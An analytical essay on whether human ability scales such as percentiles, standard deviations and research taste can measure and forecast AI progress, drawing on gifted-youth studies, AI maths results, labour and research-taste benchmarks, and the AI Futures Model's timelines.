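Extra ability seems to make a difference even among able people, although weak correlations within this group have encouraged the belief that it stops mattering above some threshold. The best evidence that it still matters comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley started at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. The study has followed more than 6,000 people, most of them identified at about age 12 or 13.

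The researchers first used ordinary school tests to find children in the top few per cent for their age, then invited them to sit the SAT, which is meant for students about to enter college. This is known as above-level testing. David Lubinski, one of the study's directors, explained in a report by Vanderbilt University (2007) that the most able high school students all score near the top, so differences between them are hard to see. The same questions are hard enough to separate twelve-year-olds. According to the Vanderbilt Kennedy Center, children who score about 700 in mathematics or 630 in the verbal section (each out of 800) before age 13 are in roughly the top 1 in 10,000.

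Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) followed up 320 people in the top 1 in 10,000 after ten years and found that they were pursuing doctorates at more than 50 times the normal rate. Vanderbilt University (2014) reported that 44 per cent had earned one by their late thirties, compared with about a quarter of the study's participants from the top 1 per cent and about 2 per cent of American adults. In a separate sample of 259 people whom a Duke University talent search had placed in the top 1 in 10,000, 37 per cent earned doctorates, which supports the 44 per cent figure.

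These results are compatible with severe range restriction. Suppose that doctorates go to the 2 per cent of people who rank highest on some mixture of ability, interest and opportunity, and that this mixture correlates at 0.5 with test scores. About 20 per cent of the top 1 per cent on the test would then earn doctorates, and about 47 per cent of the top 1 in 10,000, which is close to what happened. Within the top 1 per cent, however, the correlation between the test and the mixture would be only 0.18. The success rate can double even when the correlation is that small, because the top 1 per cent covers a wide range of ability.

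This evidence gives only limited support to the fifth premise. Millions of people have doctorates, so having one is weak evidence that someone leads a field. Children also learned from the study that they were exceptional, and many got its help entering advanced classes, which may explain some of their later success. A single score also omits whether a child was stronger in mathematics or in verbal reasoning, which predicted the kind of career they would do well in.

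### What the human correlation says about a machine

All of these correlations come from people. A teenager who wins contests usually also enjoys difficult problems and can work without supervision, and both traits help with research. An AI system may have the contest skill without these traits, so the calculation that turned 4 SD on a test into 2.4 SD on the job can't predict an AI system's performance on the job.

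The mathematician Johannes Schmitt told Quanta Magazine, for *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), that the models of 2025 made many basic errors while also producing subtle, original and correct ideas. Almost nobody with mathematical training would do both. An examiner who saw such errors in a student's work would reasonably stop looking for good ideas, and some mathematicians dismissed the models because of their errors.

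Only evidence about AI systems can settle whether a top test score predicts top work for them. So far, the findings depend heavily on the kind of work.

### From olympiads to open problems

AI systems solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and research results followed. There had been good reason to doubt that they would, because Olympiad problems have known answers and can be solved in a few hours, while a research problem may have no solution that anyone can find. In February 2026, the First Proof challenge gave entrants a week to have AI models solve ten research-level questions that mathematicians had chosen because they were unlikely to appear in training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge and the model Claude Fable 5 had settled the Jacobian conjecture,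 a famous problem in algebra.

Much harder problems were solved in the autumn. One was VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers, or matrix. For a table with *a* and *b* in its first row and *c* and *d* in its second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both formulas have many more terms, but a shortcut lets computers calculate the determinant quickly. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.

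On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture, and OpenAI released another a few hours later. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds. For a table with *n* rows, Anthropic proved that the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as

exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)),

where *c* is some positive constant. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. A polynomial such as *n*¹⁰ can be written as exp(10 log *n*), and any power of log *n* above the first eventually overtakes any fixed multiple of log *n*, so both bounds rule out every polynomial. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, which is far more than either bound requires. Both companies also supplied versions that the proof checker Lean verified.

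Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Lance Fortnow, a specialist in computational complexity, called the result the year's most important in the field. The proof is itself top work, so we don't need a correlation between test scores and research to interpret it. It also shows that contest skill can extend to research mathematics.

It is harder to tell how well the contest results predicted research success. Between the olympiad and the proof, the companies built new models and spent far more on computing, and that investment may have improved both contest scores and research results. The announcements also cover solved problems but not the share of attempts that succeed. P versus NP, the more famous problem on which VP ≠ VNP is modeled, remained open in early December.

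Besides proving theorems, leading mathematicians choose questions and explain why the answers are true. These AI systems seem to have been worse at explaining than at proving. In October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the solutions to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help, according to Aaronson (2026), in *Shtetl-Optimized*. Moshkovitz complained of unclear steps and irrelevant citations. A person who found such a proof could normally explain it to another specialist.

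A paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song shows how people can fill this gap. It gives a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. The three credit the main ideas entirely to an OpenAI model, 6.2 Astra, and say their own part was to check the argument, then simplify and clarify it.

### Paid projects

The evidence from ordinary professional work is less favourable. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects, mostly from freelancers who had completed them for clients. The projects cover 23 categories of work, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours. An agent receives the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the professional's and whether a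 reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on six of 240 freelance projects, or 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a rate of 41.3 per cent (99 projects) for Fable 5.2, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Fable 5.1 had reached 17.9 per cent. Fable 5, which helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture, had reached 15.8 per cent, so its work was unacceptable on about five projects in six.

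Each project compares the model with a specialist who took on that kind of job, so a rate of 41.3 per cent does not show that the model is a below-average worker. A champion programmer who had to design an engagement ring, animate an advertisement and draw up a floor plan would probably fail far more than 59 per cent of the projects. The index measures how much of a varied workforce one system could replace, and no single person would score well on it.

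The pattern of failures is more informative about the fifth premise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. Agents took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or testing a video game in real time. On the software tasks that METR studied, by contrast, agents' success rate fell steadily as the time people needed rose. A programming score may therefore predict performance on other programming fairly well but poorly predict performance on the rest of an office's work.

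Some failures come from a lack of skills that programming contests don't test. One of the floor-plan jobs required images of a redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 supplied a crude model and an attractive picture from an image generator, but the picture did not show the model. The Center for AI Safety says agents are especially weak at operating professional software, which affects jobs in many fields.

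### Judging research proposals

Scientific leadership also requires judging which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Such questions have no answer key, so the test uses the preferences of ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field.

The researchers initially agreed with one another 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement rose to 68 per cent for judgements they were strongly confident in. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77 per cent of the time on the 92 pairs that remained.

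Fable 5 did best of the models, agreeing on 60 per cent of pairs at its highest effort setting and 48 per cent at its lowest. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near the 50 per cent expected from guessing, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. This suggests that strength on those tests does not reliably carry over to research judgement.

However, a set of 92 pairs is too small for fine distinctions, because each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. Fable 5 is probably below the researchers, but the ranking of the models below it means little.

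The gap may also have a narrow cause. Fable 5 agreed on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60 per cent, so it must have agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. Such a bias may be easier to correct than a general lack of judgement.

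Agreement with researchers is an imperfect measure of good judgement, because nobody carried out the 92 pairs of projects to see which succeeded. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks each time it correctly disagreed with them.

### Do strengths go together across models?

Individual examples can support either answer, so some researchers have looked for a general pattern by comparing many models on many tests. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme possibilities, one in which each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability and one in which all benchmarks measure a single general ability.

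AI models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.82 between eight benchmarks, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96. Two earlier studies found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73, according to the review in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

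*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a test of code writing and one of difficult general knowledge, and suggests that the two are nearly independent. But the analysis required only five models to calculate a correlation. With so few, a true correlation anywhere between about −0.9 and 0.9 could produce a result of 0.04.

High correlations across models arise partly because the models differ so much. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates strongly with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, large, recent models outscore small, old ones at nearly everything. Buyers and forecasters usually want to compare the leading models with one another, and correlations within that group should be much weaker because those models differ less (range restriction).

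Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 allows a rough check, since it gives percentage scores for five leading models on seven tests of coding, business tasks, scientific research, computer use, office work and reading charts. The correlation between pairs of tests averages 0.52 and ranges from −0.06 to 0.94. Much of the remaining agreement comes from Fable 5.1, which scores lowest on five of the seven tests. Five models are far too few for a firm estimate, and the earlier studies used different tests, but the average correlation is lower here than in those studies, as expected from range restriction.

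The order of the models changes from test to test. GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Opus 5.5 by 9 points in scientific research and trails it by 8 in computer use, and the two are nearly tied on the Remote Labor Index, at 20.8 and 21.3 per cent. Fable 5.2 leads on most tests, but Gemini 4 Carbon does better on business tasks. Knowing which of these models is best at one kind of work helps modestly in guessing which is best at another.

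Even a perfect correlation between models' test scores and the quality of their work would not show how that work compares with people's. If every improvement in contest rating came with an improvement in freelance work, the best model could still outrank every human contestant but do worse work than most professional animators. Converting a test score into a level of work quality requires data on how the two correspond, and that relationship can change as models improve.

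The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators of the Remote Labor Index. It adjusted the judge on four older models until its average pass rate matched the human one, at about 3 per cent. The judge still put newer models in nearly the right order, but it passed far more of their projects than people did. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 per cent for people, and 18.8 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3 per cent.

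## Human ability as a measuring scale in AI forecasts

Forecasters care more about how quickly an AI system is improving than about where it ranks today. Percentiles are bad at showing this because they make steady improvement look like a slowdown. If an ability is normally distributed and each new version of a system gains 0.5 standard deviations, starting from the human average, the next four versions move it from the 50th percentile to about the 69th, 84th, 93rd and 98th.

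| Distance above the average | Percentile | Gain in percentile points | People ahead of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 SD | 50 | | 1 in 2 |
| 0.5 SD | 69 | 19 | 1 in 3 |
| 1 SD | 84 | 15 | 1 in 6 |
| 1.5 SD | 93 | 9 | 1 in 15 |
| 2 SD | 97.7 | 4 | 1 in 44 |
| 2.5 SD | 99.4 | 1.7 | 1 in 160 |
| 3 SD | 99.9 | 0.5 | 1 in 740 |

The improvement was the same at every step, but on a chart of the percentiles, progress seems to stall just below the level of the best people. A chart of the last column would suggest an acceleration, because the first step reduces the number of people ahead by a factor of 1.6 and the last by a factor of 4.6.

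OpenAI's Codeforces ratings show the effect. The later of the two o1 versions described earlier gained 27 percentile points and 415 rating points over the first. An early o3 gained only 11 percentile points over the later o1, but 1,051 rating points.

### The AI Futures Model

One way round this problem is to plot standard deviations instead of percentiles. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, does something similar in its AI Futures Model, released in December 2025. The model simulates how soon AI could take over AI research and how quickly capabilities would grow afterwards. It has 33 parameters, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. The developers say they based only some of these on data and guessed the rest.

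The milestones are mostly comparisons with people.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the top human researcher's research taste, and makes all human researchers obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Leads the company's top human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
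| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Leads the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Research taste is skill in choosing research directions and experiments and in learning from the results. The model expresses it as a multiplier on the value of each experiment. The median researcher has a taste of 1×, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SD above the median, has a taste of 3.7×. In between and beyond, taste follows a lognormal distribution, so someone *z* SDs above the median has a taste of

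*T* = 3.7^(*z*/3.1).

Each extra standard deviation (SD) multiplies taste by about 1.52, so SDs measure proportional improvement. Going from 1× to 1.52× is a gain of one SD, and so is going from 10× to 15.2×.

An AI system's position on this scale depends on its effective compute. This is the amount of computing that developers would need to train an equally capable system with the methods of some fixed date, so it grows when they use more computers and when they find better methods. The system's distance from the median researcher rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

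*z* = *a* + *b* log(*E*),

where *E* is effective compute and *a* and *b* are constants. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the system gains the same number of SDs every year, and its taste grows exponentially.

The model then multiplies taste by experiment throughput to get research effort. Throughput depends on coding labour and on the compute available for experiments. More research effort makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute and, in turn, the AI's taste.

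AI systems replace the researchers they outperform, starting with the worst, and the company's overall research taste is the average across the AI systems and the remaining researchers. If an AI system with a taste of 1× replaces every below-median researcher, the average rises by only 12 per cent. Once the system matches the 99.9th percentile and replaces nearly everyone, the average is about 3.4 times its original level. Charts and forecasts show the percentile rising from 50 to 99.9, but almost all of the effect on research comes from the second half of that range.

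A critic who summarized the model suspected that a simple average undervalues the best researchers, because they also set directions for everyone else. The developers agreed that another way of combining researchers might be better but said they had run out of time to add one. If the critic is right, a company gains less than the average implies from replacing its weakest researchers, and more from an AI system good enough to lead.

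### Extending the scale beyond people

The superintelligent researcher is defined as leading the top researcher by twice the gap between the top researcher and the median. If the top researcher is 3.1 SD above the median, the superintelligent researcher is another 6.2 SD higher, or 9.3 SD above the median. This is three times the top researcher's distance from the median, so the top researcher's taste multiplier of 3.7 is cubed, giving about 51× before any limits that the full model applies. Cubing magnifies any error in the 3.7 figure.

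| Assumed taste at the 99.9th percentile | Gain per SD | Taste at 9.3 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 1.34× | 16× |
| 3.7× | 1.52× | 51× |
| 5× | 1.68× | 125× |

If one person thinks the best researchers are 2.5 times as good as the median and another thinks they are five times as good, their twofold disagreement about people becomes an eightfold disagreement about the AI.

Measuring AI against "the top researcher" adds a further error. The best of 1,000 people is at about the 99.9th percentile on average, but in nine out of ten companies of that size, that person would be between 2.75 and 3.9 SD above the median. If taste grows by 1.52× per SD, three times that distance means a taste about 33× to 140× the median. One company could therefore have a much higher bar for superintelligence than another because it happened to hire one exceptional person.

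The same critic raised a more basic objection, admitting to no idea whether someone 9 SD above the median could find research ideas 50 times better. On a normal curve, about one person in 10²⁰ would be that far above the median, and only around 10¹¹ people have ever lived. Since 9.3 SD therefore cannot describe a rank among humans, it can only mean three times the distance from the median to the top, if each step adds as much as the last.

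The developers replied that the full model limits research taste, so growth eventually falls below the exponential curve, but they consider the curve a good approximation around the human range. They also cited a survey of 12 people, which they warned should be taken with a huge grain of salt. They used the answers to compare the growth in taste per SD between the 90th percentile and the top with the growth per SD between the median and the top. On an exponential curve, the ratio of the two would be 1. The median ratio was 1.01 if the respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind.

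The survey mildly supports the curve among people, but the forecast assumes it also holds three times as far from the median as the best person, where the respondents had no experience. A different curve through the same two points gives a very different result. If taste rose by a fixed amount per SD instead of a fixed proportion, it would still be 1× at the median and 3.7× at 3.1 SD, but only about 9× at 9.3 SD.

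Thermometer makers also have to extend a scale beyond its reference points. They can mark the freezing and boiling points of water, divide the distance into 100 degrees and continue the marks upwards, because physicists have independent ways to check that a degree near 1,000 is the same size as a degree near 50. Researchers have no such check for taste beyond that of the best human. Upper limits keep the model from producing absurd values, but researchers have to guess those limits too.

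The human multiplier also affects whether the model predicts runaway progress. Suppose taste doubles *m* times for each doubling of effective compute, and each doubling of software efficiency needs 2^*β* times as much research effort as the one before. After each doubling, the AI's better taste supplies 2^*m* times as much effort. If *m* is greater than *β*, each doubling takes less time than the last, even with a fixed supply of computers and no improvement in coding. The developers call this a taste-only singularity. It occurred in 38 per cent of simulations with the parameters that Eli Lifland, one of the developers, chose in December 2025.

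Suppose that *β* is 0.5 and that *m* is 0.45 when the 99.9th percentile of human researchers is worth 3.7×, so progress slows down. Suppose also that an AI system gains SDs at the same rate whatever an SD is worth. Raising the 3.7× estimate to 5× would then raise *m* to 0.55, and progress would accelerate. Lowering it to 2.5× would reduce *m* to 0.32. A modest disagreement about how much human researchers differ can therefore change whether the forecast is for progress to accelerate or slow down.

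### Which assumptions changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times, mostly because of evidence on coding. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) adds company revenue and coding uplift as ways of estimating how much effective compute an automated coder requires. The original model had used METR's time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take people. Coding uplift is how much AI speeds up software engineers' work. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters estimate how quickly the amount above 1 doubles. If engineers currently work at 1.5 times their unaided speed, successive doublings of that excess would bring them to 2, 3, 5 and 9 times.

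The November update changed the forecasts far more, but it didn't change the distributions from which the model draws its parameters. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration due to AI. They took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, and kept only the simulated futures that matched that figure.

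With this filter, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. A second filter, for an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, gave later dates. A simpler extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on whether it allowed for uncertainty in the parameters.

Filtering the simulations is a reasonable way to use new evidence, and it changes which parameter values matter without anyone editing them. In most of the surviving simulations, AI already had relatively high research taste by September 2026, equal to a median researcher's in the middle case. But even under Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group, a speed-up of 1.7 times by November had a probability of less than 4 per cent. The February date therefore depends on a small share of the model's simulations. Such an unlikely outcome also suggests that some parameters or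 equations may be wrong, but Lifland and colleagues could not reach strong conclusions about which ones.

### Scales that need no percentile

The time horizon measures AI ability by how long tasks take people, rather than by percentile. If AI systems progress from tasks that take a person one hour to tasks that take two hours and then four, the trend doesn't flatten when they overtake the median worker. The scale also covers long projects that no single test could include.

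This scale is weakest at the top, where forecasters need it most. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote that it was unclear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. A system that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so the trend must eventually curve upwards, but forecasters disagree about when. According to METR's note, changing the parameter for this curve could move the AI Futures Model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Most arguments about the data could not move the date that far.

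The note proposes a simpler model, which has eight parameters and leaves out research taste. It measures progress by the share of AI research work that AI can automate. If people remain the bottleneck on everything else, automating a share *f* speeds up labour by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*). Automating half the work speeds it up by a factor of 2, and automating 99 per cent by a factor of 100. The model's median date for passing 99 per cent is late 2032.

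Measuring AI by the share of tasks it automates does not require ranking people, but the share flattens near the top, as a percentile does. In the METR model, equal steps in the logarithm of effective compute would raise automation from 50 per cent to 73, 88, 95, 98 and 99.3 per cent. The last step adds just over one percentage point but raises the speed-up from about 56 times to about 150 times. The model accounts for this by treating the share as the output of an S-shaped curve, but to a reader who followed only the percentages, progress would again appear to slow.

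Other forecasters compare an AI system directly with one excellent person. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defined a superhuman coder partly by speed, as a system that completes the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as the AI company's best coder. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system for every human researcher, using 5 per cent of its computing power. This definition requires no assumption about how coding ability is distributed, but someone has to identify the best coder. It covers carrying out experiments but not choosing them.

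Another option is to compare the cost of using people and machines to reach the same result, which remains meaningful after the machine outperforms every human. But the comparison also changes when wages or computing prices change, even if neither people nor machines have become better at the work. A purely technical forecast has to separate those price changes from progress, though an employer may not care about the difference.

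### TasteVal

Until recently, forecasters had to guess how good AI systems' research taste was. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of it, the ability to design experiments on a given problem and learn from the results. They created eight AI research tasks, such as training language models and choosing their training data, and kept the details secret so that models could not have seen them.

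Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor and must finish within 120 hours of elapsed time. The system under test acts as a researcher and describes one experiment at a time. A separate AI agent, always based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. Human experts use the same coding agent, so their programming speed doesn't affect the comparison, but they get no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments.

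At least two of the study's 24 experts attempted each task, and three did on average. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline. They measure taste by a compute multiplier:

computing the expert baseline needs ÷ computing the system needs,

to reach the same score. If the best expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. When the two finish with different scores, the comparison uses the weaker one's final score and charges that side for its whole budget.

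Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), as if it needed, on average, about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert got in 40. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, mostly because of the expert's salary.

No expert attempted all eight tasks, so the "best" expert on each task was the best of fewer than 24 people. The best of three experts drawn at random from a field is, on average, at the field's 75th percentile. In another respect, the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, because its multiplier averages six runs per task while the human result is the best attempt.

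We can place these results on the AI Futures Model's scale to see how much a percentile would add. We assume that the baseline is at the 75th percentile of researchers and that the compute multiplier is the same as the model's taste. A researcher at the 75th percentile has a taste of 1.33×, so the results convert as follows.

| TasteVal multiplier | Taste relative to the median researcher | Distance above the median | Researchers at or above that level |
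|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 (lower limit) | 1.5× | 1.0 SD | 1 in 6 |
| 2.30 (estimate) | 3.1× | 2.6 SD | 1 in 250 |
| 4.37 (upper limit) | 5.8× | 4.2 SD | 1 in 65,000 |

Converting a fourfold range in computing to a scale of human ability turns it into a range from "better than most" to "better than everyone at any company". The conversion makes the result seem much more exciting, but it adds two doubtful assumptions and no new experimental evidence.

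Even without percentiles, the choice of scale affects the trend. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, leading models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before. They also compared final scores on a scale where a deliberately weak solution is 0 and the best expert's is 1. On this scale, Opus 5.5 scored only 1.14, and the trend showed no significant acceleration, with a doubling time of 14.6 months over the whole period since 2023.

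Both trends come from the same runs, but they differ because scores typically rise quickly at first and then level off, so a small improvement late in a run can take many hours of computing. A model that finds the improvement sooner gets a large compute multiplier but only a slightly higher score. The multiplier is more useful for forecasting how fast a laboratory could work, while the score is more useful to someone who wants the best solution within 40 hours.

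The compute multiplier also has a ceiling problem, because once a model passes the expert's best score, direct comparison can measure how quickly it reached that score but not how far it went beyond it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and the oldest with GPT-4, then convert the results into human units using models that overlap with both reference points. This resembles the chain of chess engines described earlier and has the same weakness. The conversion between two reference points varied by up to a factor of nine across tasks.

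Two familiar alternatives to the compute multiplier were considered and rejected. A latent-ability scale like those in item response theory would not translate into an amount of compute, and in its usual form each new result would change the scores of older models. A time horizon would need a pass mark for each task, even though TasteVal's scores are continuous. It would also need human results at every level of difficulty, whereas the compute multiplier needs them at only one point on the scale.

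### From one kind of taste to a forecast

Jaffe and Sherburn then put their trend into the AI Futures Model. They measured general capability with Epoch AI's index and found that the compute multiplier had doubled with every 4.6-point gain since December 2025. Kokotajlo's August parameters implied a doubling about every 8 points. Using the faster rate raised the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51 to 88 per cent and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

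This calculation uses a measured growth rate for taste, which is better than a guess. It does not depend on the human level, because the doubling rate is the same whether the starting point is 0.1 or 10 times an expert's level. It assumes that the rate will continue, that it applies to research at leading companies, and that the parts of taste TasteVal leaves out improve just as fast. Jaffe and Sherburn call the results naive extrapolations and not forecasts.

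Each of these assumptions is open to doubt. TasteVal's tasks run on one processor and return a clear score within minutes, while real research often has no agreed measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had not attempted this harder version, so 0.54 is a lower limit on the model's multiplier relative to them. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant.

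The models' successes also came from combining and adapting known methods. None of the 540 final solutions that an AI classifier labelled contained a structural component new to the literature. The experts' solutions contained none either, so this doesn't show that humans are superior. TasteVal therefore provides no evidence about the step from good experimental practice to ideas 50 times better than a typical researcher's.

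Choosing between whole projects may be a different skill. Fable 5 did worse than researchers on the TASTE test by Baig and colleagues, whereas its successor, Fable 5.1, had an estimated multiplier of 1.72 on TasteVal. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different models and different standards of success. But a forecast that gives an AI system a single position in standard deviations has to average over such differences, and the average may be inaccurate for both skills.

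Some bias makes the models look weaker than they are. Opus 5.5's runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts', and Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to get the best out of the models. Forcing Opus 5.0 to think longer between experiments raised its estimated multiplier from 1.29 to 2.11, though on a smaller set of tasks the gain was not statistically clear.

### Crossing the human range

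If an AI system is improving quickly, the exact width of the human range may matter less than it seems. Chess programs took about thirty years to cross that range. In 1967, Mac Hack played like a weak club member in human tournaments, and in 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. At the International Olympiad in Informatics, AI systems went from the 49th percentile in 2024 to first place in 2026. These two cases can't establish a typical speed, and the olympiad's range begins much higher because their country has already selected every contestant.

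By the numbers above, going from the median researcher's research taste (1×) to the 99.9th percentile (3.7×) takes roughly 1.9 doublings. That would take a little under six months at TasteVal's recent rate of 3.0 months per doubling, or 26 months at the rate before December 2025.

The filtered AI Futures Model produces a similar estimate. In its middle case, AI matches a median researcher in September 2026, and the median date for matching the top researcher is five months later. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead helped design TasteVal and both calculations base the width of the range on the same guess of 3.7×.

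If the guess had been 2.5×, the crossing would take 4 months at the recent rate. If it had been 5×, the crossing would take 7 months. The same disagreement changed the superintelligent researcher's taste by a factor of eight, but it moves this date by only three months. An error in the human range therefore matters much more when a forecast uses that range to measure progress beyond the best human than when the forecast ends at the best human.

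The growth rate is a bigger source of uncertainty. The confidence interval for TasteVal's doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, which gives a crossing time of 3 to 9 months if the trend lasts.

### What parity with top researchers would imply

Forecasters who agree on when AI will match the best researchers can still disagree about what happens next. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about this directly in a pilot survey after the release of GPT-5 in 2025. The respondents were eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records in general forecasting competitions.

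The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow over a two-year period by at least the same factor as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20 per cent among the AI experts and 8 per cent among the superforecasters.

The survey then asked participants to suppose that AI had reached various levels of research ability. Supposing that AI beat people at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, hardly changed the forecasts, partly because many participants already expected this by 2027. When participants supposed that AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups' forecasts converged, with medians of 20.5 per cent for the experts and 18 per cent for the superforecasters. When they supposed that a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human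 researchers, the AI experts thought a tripling more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The implications of "better than human researchers" depended heavily on what the AI was better at. The AI experts' forecast barely changed if AI matched researchers on month-long projects, but more than doubled if AI could replace them. This fits the idea that replacing researchers requires every skill a project depends on, including those a test leaves out. However, a median from eight people can change a good deal if one of them answers differently, and METR treats the results as only suggestive.

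### Why some human thresholds are worth keeping

These problems are a reason to stop treating human ability as a scale with equal units that extends far beyond the most able people. Human levels are still useful as reference points, because some of the most important changes happen when an AI system passes a particular level and someone makes a different decision as a result.

Comparing AI with humans is most clearly useful when the question is whether AI can replace staff. The November update calls an AI researcher superhuman if a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. This threshold clearly matters, even if we don't know how many SDs separate those researchers from the median. Progress depends on how many talented people a company can hire and keep until AI reaches that point, after which the company can expand its research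 staff by buying more computers.

A threshold based on whether a company would give up its people also handles uneven abilities better than an average does. A system could have superb experimental taste but be unable to choose a worthwhile problem. Its average might be well above the top researcher's, but the company would still keep someone to choose problems. The threshold accounts for that weakness, as well as for costs and reliability.

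However, a system that passes the threshold in one field has not necessarily passed it in others. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to the step from a superhuman AI researcher to a system that beats top experts at virtually everything. That step may require data from outside AI research that automated researchers cannot easily collect. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic provides little evidence about this step. The AI Futures Model's developers describe their translation from research ability to general ability as very rough.

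The objection is strongest for work with slow feedback. An AI researcher can test a training method in hours, but it may take years to learn whether a medical treatment or business strategy succeeded. An AI system that matches the top AI researcher could make it easier to build systems for those fields, but the wait for results would remain. A forecast can account for this difference by naming the job and the people that AI will replace.
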